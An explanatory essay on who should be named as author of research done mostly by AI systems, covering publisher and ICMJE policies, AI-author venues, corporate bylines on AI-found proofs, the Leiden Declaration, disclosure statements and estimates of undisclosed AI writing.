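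Publishers also differ on AI-generated images. Suppose the hydrologist asks an AI tool to draw a schematic of a river basin. Elsevier allows AI help with flow charts, timelines and schematic illustrations if the caption names the tool and explains its use. Springer Nature generally does not allow generative AI images, and its definition of an image includes scientific diagrams, though not flow charts or simple graphs. *Science* required the editors' explicit permission. For images that record observations, such as microscope images and X-rays, Elsevier forbids authors to use AI to create or alter the content, and they must use established image-processing software even to adjust brightness or contrast.

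### What ICMJE changed in January 2026

ICMJE (2024) added guidance on acknowledging AI-assisted work and on using AI in peer review, but spread it across the rules on authorship, editorial responsibilities and manuscript preparation. ICMJE (2026) expanded the guidance and gave it its own section, Section V, with parts for authors, reviewers and editors. The same revision updated ICMJE's guidance on scientific misconduct.

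Most of ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* is familiar. It repeats that chatbots cannot be authors and refers back to the older sections on disclosure. Authors must check AI output for errors and bias, be able to assert that neither the text nor the images contain plagiarism, and give full citations for quoted material. They cannot use AI-generated material as a primary source. The most serious consequences are for failing to disclose AI use. A journal may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, may treat the omission as misconduct.

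ICMJE regards a submission as the authors' privileged communication, so a reviewer may not upload it to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. Reviewers must also tell the journal which tool they used and why. The confidentiality rule allows for secure systems, but publishers differ on how reviewers may use them. Springer Nature says that limited use of a manuscript in a secure or institutionally approved tool may be acceptable. Elsevier lets reviewers use private AI tools to improve the wording of a report or search the literature, but tells them not to upload any part of the manuscript. A reviewer who pastes a paragraph into a university's secure chatbot might therefore comply with Springer Nature's rules but break Elsevier's.

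Editors have the longest list of duties. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells them to ask authors about AI and to remember that some will not answer truthfully. Journals need a policy on AI in peer review and must make sure that authors, reviewers and editors know about it. Journals that use AI for copy-editing or production should say so in their information for authors. Editors are responsible for the accuracy of any podcasts, patient summaries or educational questions their journal makes with AI. ICMJE thus holds journals responsible for the AI output they publish, much as it does authors.

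### AI-generated papers with only human names

Under some publishers' rules, an AI-generated paper might be unacceptable even if the researcher leaves the system off the byline and discloses what it did.

In August, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) set out a framework that sorts AI use by risk instead of by tool. Green uses, such as cleaning data or stress-testing a research question, add no new intellectual content. Amber uses, such as suggesting a method or finding patterns in data, can add such content, and authors must be able to show that a person exercised judgement over the result. Red uses are forbidden. They include invented data, AI authors, undisclosed use of a language model for core research reasoning, and hypotheses, analyses or conclusions that an AI generated but the authors present as human work.

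Taken literally, two of those prohibitions apply only to concealment, so an author who disclosed that an AI had devised the hypothesis and drawn the conclusions would not break them. But Springer Nature also states that AI must not determine conclusions, and that researchers should not use it to write entire manuscripts or interpret data. The agent in the flood example would have done all three, so a Springer Nature journal could reject the paper on the ground that the AI had replaced scholarly judgement, even if the agent's operator disclosed everything.

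Elsevier allows AI in study design, coding and data analysis if the authors describe its use reproducibly in Methods. It is much stricter about the manuscript, which must reflect the authors' own analysis, interpretation and ideas. One of its examples of inappropriate use is generating sections without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author. An agent could therefore run much of a study for an Elsevier journal, but someone would have to understand the results well enough to contribute their own analysis and interpretation. ACM's rules have a similar effect because they require everyone on the byline to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. If nobody did, the paper has no eligible author and ACM's rules provide no way to publish it.

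It is hard to predict how editors would apply these rules to a study openly disclosed as AI-generated, because the policies mostly describe AI as help for a person who is already doing the research. The researcher should describe the AI's part to the editor before submitting, so that the editor can object before the paper spends several months in review.

### Checking a rule before submitting

Second-hand lists of policies go out of date quickly. The compilation that preserves WAME's wording also lists *Science* as not allowing AI-generated text, which stopped being true in November 2023. Springer Nature reversed its policy on copy-editing within eight months. The only safe source is the publisher's own page, read on the day of submission, and a dated copy is useful in case an editor later applies a newer rule.

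Individual journals can be stricter than their publisher, so an author should read the journal's instructions as well as the publisher's page, and follow the stricter rule where they differ. Most journals with an AI policy ask for disclosure, but a few prohibit AI-generated content altogether.

The consequences of a mistake have grown. According to Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement*, COPE now tells journals to retract a paper when they cannot verify its authorship, when accountability is uncertain, or when they find misrepresentation such as undisclosed AI use. A journal that discovered a fictitious person on a byline would have at least two of these grounds for retraction. 404 Media reported that arXiv bans authors for a year if they submit obviously AI-generated work.

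### Venues for AI authors

The Agents4Science conference reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as the main author. AI systems and human experts served as reviewers, and the organisers accepted about 19% of the complete submissions. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, found the papers she read technically correct but neither interesting nor important. That is one reviewer's opinion, and agents have improved a great deal since, but it suggests that checking for errors was the easier part of reviewing the papers.

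If an Agents4Science paper contains a mistake, the human co-authors are the only ones on the byline who can answer for it. Even a co-author who rated the analysis as almost entirely the AI's work can probably say which system did it and supply the logs.

aiXiv is a platform for both human and AI scientists, which Pengsong Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. They argued that journals were reluctant to take AI-generated work and that existing preprint servers did too little to check quality. On aiXiv, a person or an agent submits a research proposal or a finished paper, reviewers that include AI agents criticise it, and the submitter revises it and tries again. Software can submit through a programming interface, so nobody has to fill in a form. Zhang and colleagues found that this cycle improved the proposals and papers.

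Review can reduce the number of corrections a paper needs, but readers still need someone to contact when an error gets through. An agent could revise its own paper if someone were still running it. Otherwise, whoever operated the agent has to respond, which is possible only if the platform has a record of who that was. Readers should look for the name of that person or organisation before relying on a paper from aiXiv.

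AgentRxiv, which Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor introduced in 2025, is closer to a research tool than a place to publish. It is a shared server where groups of AI agents, called agent laboratories, post reports and retrieve one another's. Schmidgall and Moor asked the agents to find better ways of prompting a language model to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model initially solved 70.2% of them. Agents that could read their own earlier reports raised this to 78.2%, and several laboratories that shared reports reached 79.8%.

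The experiment shows why agents might benefit from a literature of their own. It also shows how an error could spread, since an agent that builds on a false report may produce another false report before any person has read the first. Here, the researchers who run the laboratories are responsible, which works when one team is in charge. On an open server with many operators, somebody would have to trace which later reports had used the faulty one and notify their operators.

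Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind The AI Scientist, submitted its system's work to an ordinary venue instead. The manuscript that scored well enough for acceptance at the ICLR 2025 workshop was about compositional regularization, a way of training neural networks that was meant to help them generalise but mostly did not. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focused on negative results like this one. The manuscript wrongly credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The company found the mistake and reported it publicly.

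The team withdrew the manuscript after review, so the workshop never published it, and it is not an example of an AI author in the scientific record. The team did publish its own account of the system in *Nature* in 2026, with human authors. The team answers for that article, and it also answered for the machine's manuscript when it corrected the manuscript's citation and withdrew it.

A paper with an AI on the byline can also be awkward to cite. ICMJE and Elsevier tell researchers not to cite AI as an author, and in 2023 *Science* ruled out citing sources written even partly by AI tools. If the hydrologist wants to build on a paper from Agents4Science, the reference must either cite an AI as an author or misstate the byline by leaving it out. ICMJE and Elsevier probably had in mind people who cite a chatbot's answer as evidence, but their wording covers this case too, so the hydrologist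 should ask the editor how to write the reference.

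## Deciding whose name goes on work done mostly by AI

Since almost no journal accepts an AI system as an author, researchers who publish AI-generated work usually have to put another name on it. They can name the people who prompted the system and checked its output, the company that built it, or a collaboration with a full list of contributors, or use a pseudonym. They can still name the system itself on a company's website or a personal page, where AI developers released several of their best-known proofs in 2026.

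| Name on the byline | Who answers a reader's question | Who signs the licence | Who corrects the paper | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people who prompted and checked | They do, as far as they understand the work and kept the logs | They do | They do | They do, even for ideas they did not have |
| The company that built the model | Whichever employee the company chooses | An employee with authority to sign | The company | The company, and its staff only if it names them |
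| The model | Nobody, unless its operator steps in | The operator or a human co-author | The operator or a human co-author | The model in name, its developer in practice |
| A collaboration with a full list | A contact person, who can pass the question to the right member | A representative of the members | The members, under their own rules | Everyone on the list, in small shares |
| A pseudonym | The person behind it, if the publisher can reach them | That person, under their legal name | That person | Nobody, until the person claims it |

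Signing the licence is the easiest of these jobs, because any person or company that holds the rights can do it. In the United States, a text that no human wrote may have no copyright to license, but a publisher will probably still want a signature.

### A company on the byline

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, and the model found an infinite family of better ones. The technical paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, has a single author, "OpenAI". Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* cites it under the same name.

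The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed this byline in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. His co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process. Fortnow agreed in this case.

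The closest comparison Fortnow could find was the paper on the Higgs boson from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN. Its author line reads only "ATLAS Collaboration", and the names of nearly three thousand authors come at the end. Fortnow thinks that if OpenAI formally published its paper, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, and name at least a corresponding author to deal with conflicts of interest and copyright. He would leave out the mathematicians whose papers were in the training data, because researchers cite the work they rely on rather than making its authors co-authors.

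The comparison supports Bubeck's view of credit, since particle physicists often treat building the instrument as a contribution that earns authorship. But it counts against OpenAI's byline, which named no one, whereas ATLAS lists thousands of people. A commenter on Fortnow's post made a similar complaint, pointing out that other papers with many contributors credit them all. The commenter attributed the omission to marketing before the company's stock market listing, which is a guess, but the objection doesn't depend on the motive.

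Nine outside mathematicians partly made up for the missing names. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues presented a shorter, human-verified version of the proof, traced its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians, and added reflections under their own names. A reader who gets stuck on the argument can write to any of them. But they answer only for their own version, and questions about how the model reached the original would still have to go to the company.

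Mixed bylines have a similar problem. Soon after the announcement, Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, improved the result in a solo paper. Researchers often merge papers like these, but Fortnow didn't expect that here, and the best byline he could suggest for a merged paper was Sawin and OpenAI. Sawin would then be the only author a reader could write to, even about the part the model produced.

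The ten results from Astra, which OpenAI released in August, show how a company behaves when it has to answer for a paper. OpenAI says that Astra found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote versions that a computer could check. When mathematicians complained about missing citations, OpenAI responded faster than many human authors do. According to Scientific American, it reworded its claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade and promised to update the paper that week.

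Stephen Miller had gone further and alleged research misconduct. Journals usually refer such charges to the institution where the research took place, but here the author and the institution are the same company. Fournier-Facio, who was more sympathetic to OpenAI's mathematicians, argued that the company now participates fully in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. Those standards are harder to enforce against an author with no university, funder or academic career.

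Some questions also need an answer from a particular person. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. Later that year, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász writes that some people were upset because OpenAI had joined in after hearing rumours of progress by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. He adds that mathematicians have always scooped one another, and that OpenAI denies that a confidential conversation was in the model's training data. To settle such a dispute, somebody has to establish who heard what and when, and a list of the people on the project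 would at least show whom to ask.

### A released model as a tool

Fortnow hopes that OpenAI will eventually release the model behind the unit distance proof. If an outsider then used it to solve another open problem, perhaps with a single prompt, he thinks OpenAI would not have to be a co-author. He considers a released model a tool, so the researcher should disclose what it did but no longer needs to include the people who made it as authors.

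This rule makes more sense as a way to assign accountability than credit. Before a model is released, only the company has the logs and can run it again. After the release, the user has the record of the session, and a doubtful reader can try the same prompt. As a way to assign credit, the rule looks arbitrary, because the same prompt could produce the same proof the day before the release and the day after, and the developers would have contributed just as much to it.

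Most mathematicians seem to work this way already. Abrishami found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In 6%, the researchers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). arXiv forbids AI authors, so the people who posted these preprints put their own names on them.

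Alpöge's work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows what a person takes on by accepting responsibility for work done mostly by AI. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of describing its points with complex numbers. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. Alpöge had used Claude to write the nearly 100-page paper, and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called it so poorly written that it would take a while to check. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that Alpöge publicly accepted the blame for the write-up. Another mathematician, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago, then wrote a note that clarified the argument. Experts spent time on the paper because the result was famous, and few AI-generated papers can expect that attention.

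Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, says the people on the byline must oversee the agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. Someone who types a prompt and posts the output has not overseen the agents carefully and may be unable to answer those questions.

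The people on the byline also need to know how much credit they can fairly take. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026), the mathematician Qi Guo of Renmin University of China would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Guo would still credit contributions such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking mathematical responsibility. On this view, answering for a paper earns some credit in itself. But the tools keep improving, so a contribution that deserved credit in spring might deserve none by autumn. Etingof and Gerovitch would make the byline matter less for careers by having hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination than on papers alone.

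Fortnow also imagines writing a paper with a student by email. Both seem to put in equal effort, so both will be authors. Then Fortnow discovers the student was mostly pasting Fortnow's emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the byline but would find it strange to publish the paper as the sole author.

Publishing alone feels strange because a sole author seems to claim credit for all the ideas. If the paper explains what ChatGPT contributed, the remaining author can publish alone without misleading anyone. But the discovery also gives them less reason to trust the paper. They had assumed that another person understood half of it and would defend that half, but nobody does. Before submitting, they need to check the student's half as if a stranger had written it.

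In another of Fortnow's examples, someone builds an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes its own. Fortnow considers the builder the author, but leaves open the case where someone merely tells an ordinary agent to go and prove theorems. A commenter noted that, according to OpenAI's paper, an AI had written the prompt for the unit distance proof. Prompting is therefore a poor test of who should be an author. A more useful test is who decided to publish the result, because that person had the chance to check it first.

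### The model's own name

OpenAI signs its papers as a company, but Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to the same *Quanta* article. One of Fortnow's readers had already noticed this when Anthropic announced its own disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

"Claude" is a more accurate name than "OpenAI" for what produced a proof, but it doesn't identify anyone a reader could contact. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes how Anthropic's staff ran the model on the problem. Isolated copies developed approaches, which one copy then summarised and passed to further copies. A reader who asked Claude a question about the proof now would reach a different copy, so Anthropic would have to answer the question, sign any licence and correct any mistake.

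The company that developed the model also gets much of the credit. In November, a few hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of computational problem, are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the proofs as announced by the two companies. A developer that names its model as the author gives up little recognition, since the model is its product.

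Some physicists have tried naming a person as a proxy for the AI. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 arXiv paper by four theoretical physicists who had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively. They listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author "on behalf of" the model. Weil can reply to emails and sign forms, which ChatGPT cannot. But the physicists who worked with the model probably know more about what it did, so the proxy adds little accountability. Listing Weil this way also makes it hard to tell whether he personally contributed to the physics.

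Researchers ran into these difficulties well before 2026. In 2022 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Gothenburg, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write a paper about itself, and submitted it to a journal with GPT-3 as first author. The submission form required a surname, so Osmanovic Thunström entered "None". It also required a phone number and an email address, which had to come from Osmanovic Thunström and an adviser, Steinn Steingrimsson. When the form asked whether all the authors consented and whether any had a conflict of interest, Osmanovic Thunström put both questions to GPT-3, which agreed to be first author and reported no conflicts. The paper was on the French preprint server HAL and awaiting review at the journal when Osmanovic Thunström described the experience in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*.

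A few papers listed ChatGPT as an author around the start of 2023, but it was later removed from some of the bylines. *Nurse Education in Practice* published an editorial by Siobhan O'Connor and ChatGPT, then issued a correction that left O'Connor as the only author. A preprint on ChatGPT's performance in American medical licensing exams also named it as an author, but the version published in *PLOS Digital Health* did not.

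Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has credited a computer called Shalosh B. Ekhad as an author since the late 1980s, on joint papers and some solo ones. The name is Hebrew for "3B1", after the AT&T computer that Zeilberger first used. Journals published Ekhad's papers, and the credit caused little confusion because mathematicians knew whose computer it was. Claude, by contrast, has millions of users, so readers who see its name on a paper from an unknown source learn almost nothing about who ran it.

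### Pseudonyms

In 1975 the physicist Jack Hetherington listed his cat, under the name F.D.C. Willard, as co-author of a paper in *Physical Review Letters*. He had written "we" throughout, learned that the journal would object to this from a single author, and did not want to retype the paper. The cat was later listed as the sole author of an article in a French magazine. The joke did little harm, because Hetherington had done the work and could answer for it.

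French campaigners invented the researcher Camille Noûs in 2020 to protest against judging scientists as individuals, and to represent everyone whose work a paper builds on. The surname plays on the French word for "we". Within a year, Noûs had appeared on nearly 200 papers alongside real researchers. The real co-authors still had to answer for those papers, since nobody could request data from an invented collective author.

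These examples suggest that a fictitious co-author is fairly harmless when the real authors are also on the byline and readers know the co-author is invented. An AI-generated paper under an invented human name meets neither condition, because the name hides both the system and the person who ran it.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to settle the question collectively. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out on 2 June, after a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University the previous September. A working group of 16 spent eight months on the text. One member, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, reported never having debated such a short text so much (Sloman, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026).

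The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for "humans within the mathematical community", which rules out naming the model as an author. When mathematicians use automated techniques in published work, the human authors alone remain responsible for whether the arguments are correct and the citations complete. Because AI tools often fail to attribute ideas, the authors should look for the sources that made a result possible. If they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. The declaration also calls on mathematical societies to lead in setting rules for authorship.

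It describes mathematical results as belonging to specific authors who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. It doesn't mention corporate authors directly, but a byline that reads only "OpenAI" fits that description badly.

The International Mathematical Union, the main global organisation for mathematics, endorsed the declaration, as did the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society. Two organisations that work on computer-aided mathematics, the Mathlib Initiative and Carnegie Mellon's ICARM institute, also endorsed it, so support extends beyond people who want to keep computers out of the subject. The declaration had 37 verified signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, and later had more than 4,400. Its supporters include Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist who avoids using AI for mathematical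 ideas, and Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of computer-checked proof.

Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because of the passage on authorship. Michael Harris, a member of the working group, reported on Silicon Reckoner that several told him an AI system that generates a valid proof should, in some circumstances, count as its author. These comments came from readers of one blog, so they are not evidence of how common the objection is. Other critics object to the declaration more generally. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger profbachman argues that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to preserve its values.

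In its August statement, OpenAI expressed respect for the signatories but contradicted them by crediting Astra with the proofs. One of the declaration's authors told Harris privately that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and no credit. Both sides assign responsibility to people or to a company that employs them, but they disagree about credit. OpenAI's position more accurately describes where the proofs came from, although it is also convenient for a company that sells the system. A commenter on Harris's blog proposed a stricter principle, that whoever gets credit for a publication's good points should also take the blame for its bad ones, and doubted that AI companies would accept it.

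The declaration doesn't prevent anyone from using AI-generated results. In an exchange on Silicon Reckoner, one participant pointed out that journals could publish only human authors while mathematicians kept citing results such as the unit distance proof.

### One flood paper under five bylines

Suppose a hydrologist asks a commercial AI agent whether soil moisture readings improve flood forecasts for a river basin. The agent designs the study, leaves out three river gauges, runs the analysis and writes the paper. The hydrologist checks the paper's interpretation of the results and revises the text. A statistician re-runs the code, tests the results against another year's data and helps revise the conclusions. A doctoral student corrects the references. Six months after publication, an engineer at a water authority notices that the three gauges are on the stretch of river that floods most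 often and wants to know why they were left out.

Suppose a hydrologist and a statistician publish a forecasting study that an AI agent mostly carried out. An engineer writes to the hydrologist about gauges left out of the study, and the hydrologist finds in the saved log that the agent dropped them because each had a month of missing readings. The statistician puts them back, the forecasts get worse, and the two authors send the journal a correction. They also signed the licence when the journal accepted the paper. Because they get credit for a study that the agent mostly carried out, their disclosure needs to make its part clear. A student who corrected the references belongs in the acknowledgements, because that work is not enough for authorship.

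**The company that built the agent** never chose the question, saw the data or agreed to publish, so it has no reason to sign a licence or a correction. Its staff could explain how the agent usually treats missing readings, but not what happened in this study. It would deserve no more credit than the maker of any other tool. If its own employees had run the study with an unreleased agent, they would have the log and could correct the paper. The company could then authorise one of them to sign, but the engineer would still need the name of one of those employees.

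If the byline names the agent, the engineer has nobody to write to, and a new session of the agent could only guess why the gauges are missing. The hydrologist could sign the licence and correct the paper if the platform had recorded who submitted it. The byline would correctly show what did most of the work, and the company would get some free publicity.

The three people could publish as a collaboration, the Basin Forecasting Collaboration, and list their names and roles at the end. The hydrologist would sign for the group, take the engineer's question and send in the correction. For three people, this only adds a step between the reader and the names, and it gives the student a share of an author's credit. A group name would be more useful if thirty people at eight institutes had maintained the gauges and checked the results, because the person who looked after the three missing gauges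 might know why they failed.

The hydrologist might want a pseudonym if they work for the water authority and fear losing their job over a paper that criticises its forecasts. A journal that accepted pseudonyms could keep the hydrologist's real name on file, have them sign the licence and forward the engineer's email. The hydrologist could then reply and correct the paper without revealing who they are, but could not list the paper when applying for a job. Without a reason like this, a pseudonym only makes the author harder to reach.

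The hydrologist and the statistician should be the authors of this paper, with the hydrologist as guarantor. If nobody had checked the analysis or kept the log, the engineer could not get a reliable answer no matter who was named as an author, and the hydrologist should not submit the paper until someone had checked the analysis.

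## Disclosing what the AI did

Researchers who put their names on an AI-generated study need to tell readers what the system did, usually in a disclosure statement. A useful statement covers the tool and its version, the task the authors gave it, the parts of the paper it affected, what people checked, and who takes responsibility. Most of the journal editors in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study in health professions education, expected authors to name the tool, describe the task and accept responsibility, but authors often left these out or put them in the wrong place. Readers with doubts about the paper also need to know which parts the tool affected and what people checked, because these details show where a mistake could have got through.

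In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, Hendrik De Bie (2026) suggests writing an AI statement a bit like a methods section. Authors should name the section, theorem or lemma that AI helped with, and explain whether it explored ideas, proved something or reviewed a proof. De Bie warns that "proofreading" is vague because it could mean checking a proof or checking its English. Authors should also disclose money or early access to models from AI companies, and say so if they used no AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* recommends a separate section for all automated tools, including proof assistants. For papers typeset in LaTeX, CTAN's *mathAIdisclose* package links each disclosure to a numbered theorem or lemma.

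Guo would normally leave the product's name out of the public statement, to avoid advertising it, and put exact details in a separate record when they are technically necessary. But a single plain mention does little to advertise a product, and if users later discover that one version of a tool mishandles missing data, readers can find the affected papers only if the authors named that version.

### Two statements for one paper

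Suppose an AI agent did most of the flood-forecasting study, and the hydrologist and the statistician disclose it like this:

> The authors used AI tools in preparing this work. They reviewed the output and take full responsibility for the content.

From these two sentences, a reader learns only that AI was involved somewhere. The authors could have written the same thing if a chatbot had only corrected their punctuation, so the reader cannot tell whether a person or a machine designed the study. "Reviewed" could mean anything from re-running the analysis to skimming the abstract.

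An adequate statement is longer:

> We used an AI agent (product name, version 4.1) from 3 to 14 March 2026. It designed the study, selected the river gauges, wrote and ran the analysis code, and drafted every section. It left out three gauges because each had a month of missing readings. The hydrologist chose the question, checked the interpretation and revised the text. The statistician re-ran the code, tested the results on another year's data and helped revise the conclusions. A doctoral student corrected the references. Nobody tested how leaving out the gauges affects the forecasts. The hydrologist is the guarantor and holds the agent's logs.

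An engineer at the water authority could learn from this statement why the gauges are missing, without writing to anyone. A reviewer could see that a person had checked the code but not the choice of data, and could ask for the missing test before publication. The authors might run it themselves, since few people would want to publish an admission that nobody had. The statement doesn't prove that anyone did the checks or did them well.

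Published disclosures are often detailed on some points and vague or silent on others. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues name the model they used to sort other authors' disclosures into categories, give the date, and state that Perlis takes responsibility for the output. They do not say in that statement how anyone checked the categories. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) disclose that they used Claude Code to develop code, and that they drafted the text themselves before Claude Opus 5 edited it throughout. They also released the code, so readers can test it.

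### How often authors disclose

Medical journals have the largest counts of AI disclosure, because some of them ask every author about AI at submission. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two research letters in JAMA that reported the answers. In the first, Perlis and colleagues examined more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between 29 August 2023 and 31 October 2025. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of them, and the rate rose from 1.71% at the start of the period to 5.97% at the end. About two thirds of the disclosed uses were correcting or refining language, 7.3% were developing statistical models, and 5.5% were drafting.

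In the second letter, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted AI disclosures in 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%). Among these, 87% reported using it to improve their writing, and 6.1% (87 manuscripts) reported using it to generate data or other output. Nearly a third of the disclosures did not name the specific tool.

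In surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers report having used AI in their research, according to *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, a preprint of the BMJ study. The gap between these figures and disclosure rates is partly due to the different questions asked. A researcher who once used a chatbot to plan an experiment would answer yes in a survey, but might have nothing to disclose about the next manuscript. Still, both research teams thought authors were underreporting.

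Disclosures are even rarer in published papers. He and Bu, of Peking University, examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that explicitly disclosed the use of AI writing tools, about 0.1%, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles, or 2.5%. Readers don't see disclosures made only to the editor, but these samples differ from the JAMA and BMJ ones, so the lower rates don't prove that disclosures get lost between submission and publication.

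Mathematicians now disclose AI use much more often. De Bie opened every new arXiv paper in the classical analysis (math.CA) and representation theory (math.RT) categories from 14 to 18 September 2026, and read any statement about AI use.

| AI statement | math.CA | math.RT | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
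| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

Of the 152 papers in De Bie's sample, 61 (40%) acknowledged some use of AI. Abrishami had found 25% across arXiv mathematics in August, but De Bie's sample is small, covers only two fields and comes from a later month, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth. Medical authors mostly disclosed help with language, while most of the mathematicians who disclosed AI use had used it for the mathematics itself.

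### What the wording of a paper can reveal

Researchers estimate how many authors don't disclose their use of AI by looking for traces of it in the text. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". Saad and Ting counted how often 38 such words appeared in 207,111 astronomy papers first posted on arXiv between January 2015 and June 2026.

Turning a word count into a share of papers takes an extra assumption. Suppose a share *p* of papers had AI help, and that those papers use marker words at *E* times the normal rate. The average rate across all papers, as a multiple of the normal rate, is then:

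*R* = 1 + *p*(*E* − 1)

Saad and Ting measured an *R* of about 2.6 for 2025. *R* would have that value if 40% of papers used the words at five times the normal rate and the rest used them at the normal rate, or if every paper used them at 2.6 times the normal rate. The counts alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Saad and Ting estimated *E* from 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model. They estimated the normal rate from papers posted before 2020 and had to assume how it would have changed since then without AI.

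Their main estimate is that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 carried a trace of AI writing, with a statistical margin of error of 8 percentage points. If human use of the marker words had stopped rising in 2020, the estimate would be about 80%. None of their alternative estimates was below 36%. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed AI use, about one for every 66 with a trace. The estimated share with a trace reached 87% in the first half of 2026. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that He and Bu's ratio for journals in early 2025 was about 40 to one.

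The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that marker words are as common in papers that disclose AI use as in those that don't. But even by the lowest estimate, more than 40 papers show traces of AI use for each one that discloses it.

Saad and Ting also tested for false positives by running the same methods on words unrelated to AI, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". An older method, which checks only whether a word appears in a paper, gave an apparent AI share of 51% from these neutral words because papers had become longer and each word was more likely to appear at least once. Their own model had a similar error until they calibrated it against the papers with disclosures. An estimate of AI writing is therefore hard to trust unless the researchers also report their method's false positives.

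Other researchers use detectors that classify each text. One detector maker, unslop (2026), scored 12,750 arXiv papers, with the threshold set to flag 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. At that threshold, its detector flagged about a third of new papers. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on economics papers. Pangram classified at least one 300-word passage as AI in almost half of the arXiv papers and roughly a quarter of the National Bureau of Economic Research working papers, but one flagged passage doesn't mean that AI generated the whole paper.

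Even with a low false-positive rate, many of a detector's accusations can be wrong if few authors used AI. unslop reports that its detector catches 85% of AI-written academic text. Suppose 20 papers in a batch of 1,000 are AI-written. The detector would flag about 17 of them and about 4 of the other 980, so roughly one accusation in five would be wrong. If 300 were AI-written, it would flag about 255 of them and about 3 of the other 700. An editor would therefore need to know how common AI writing was in the batch to judge how likely a flag was to be correct.

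The 0.4% also comes from papers written before people had read much AI prose. Saad and Ting suggest that authors may pick up its vocabulary from reading, without using a model on their own manuscript. If so, detectors will flag more human writing than they did in tests on older papers. Saad and Ting also note that the change in vocabulary is strongest among non-native English speakers, many of whom probably used AI only to correct their English.

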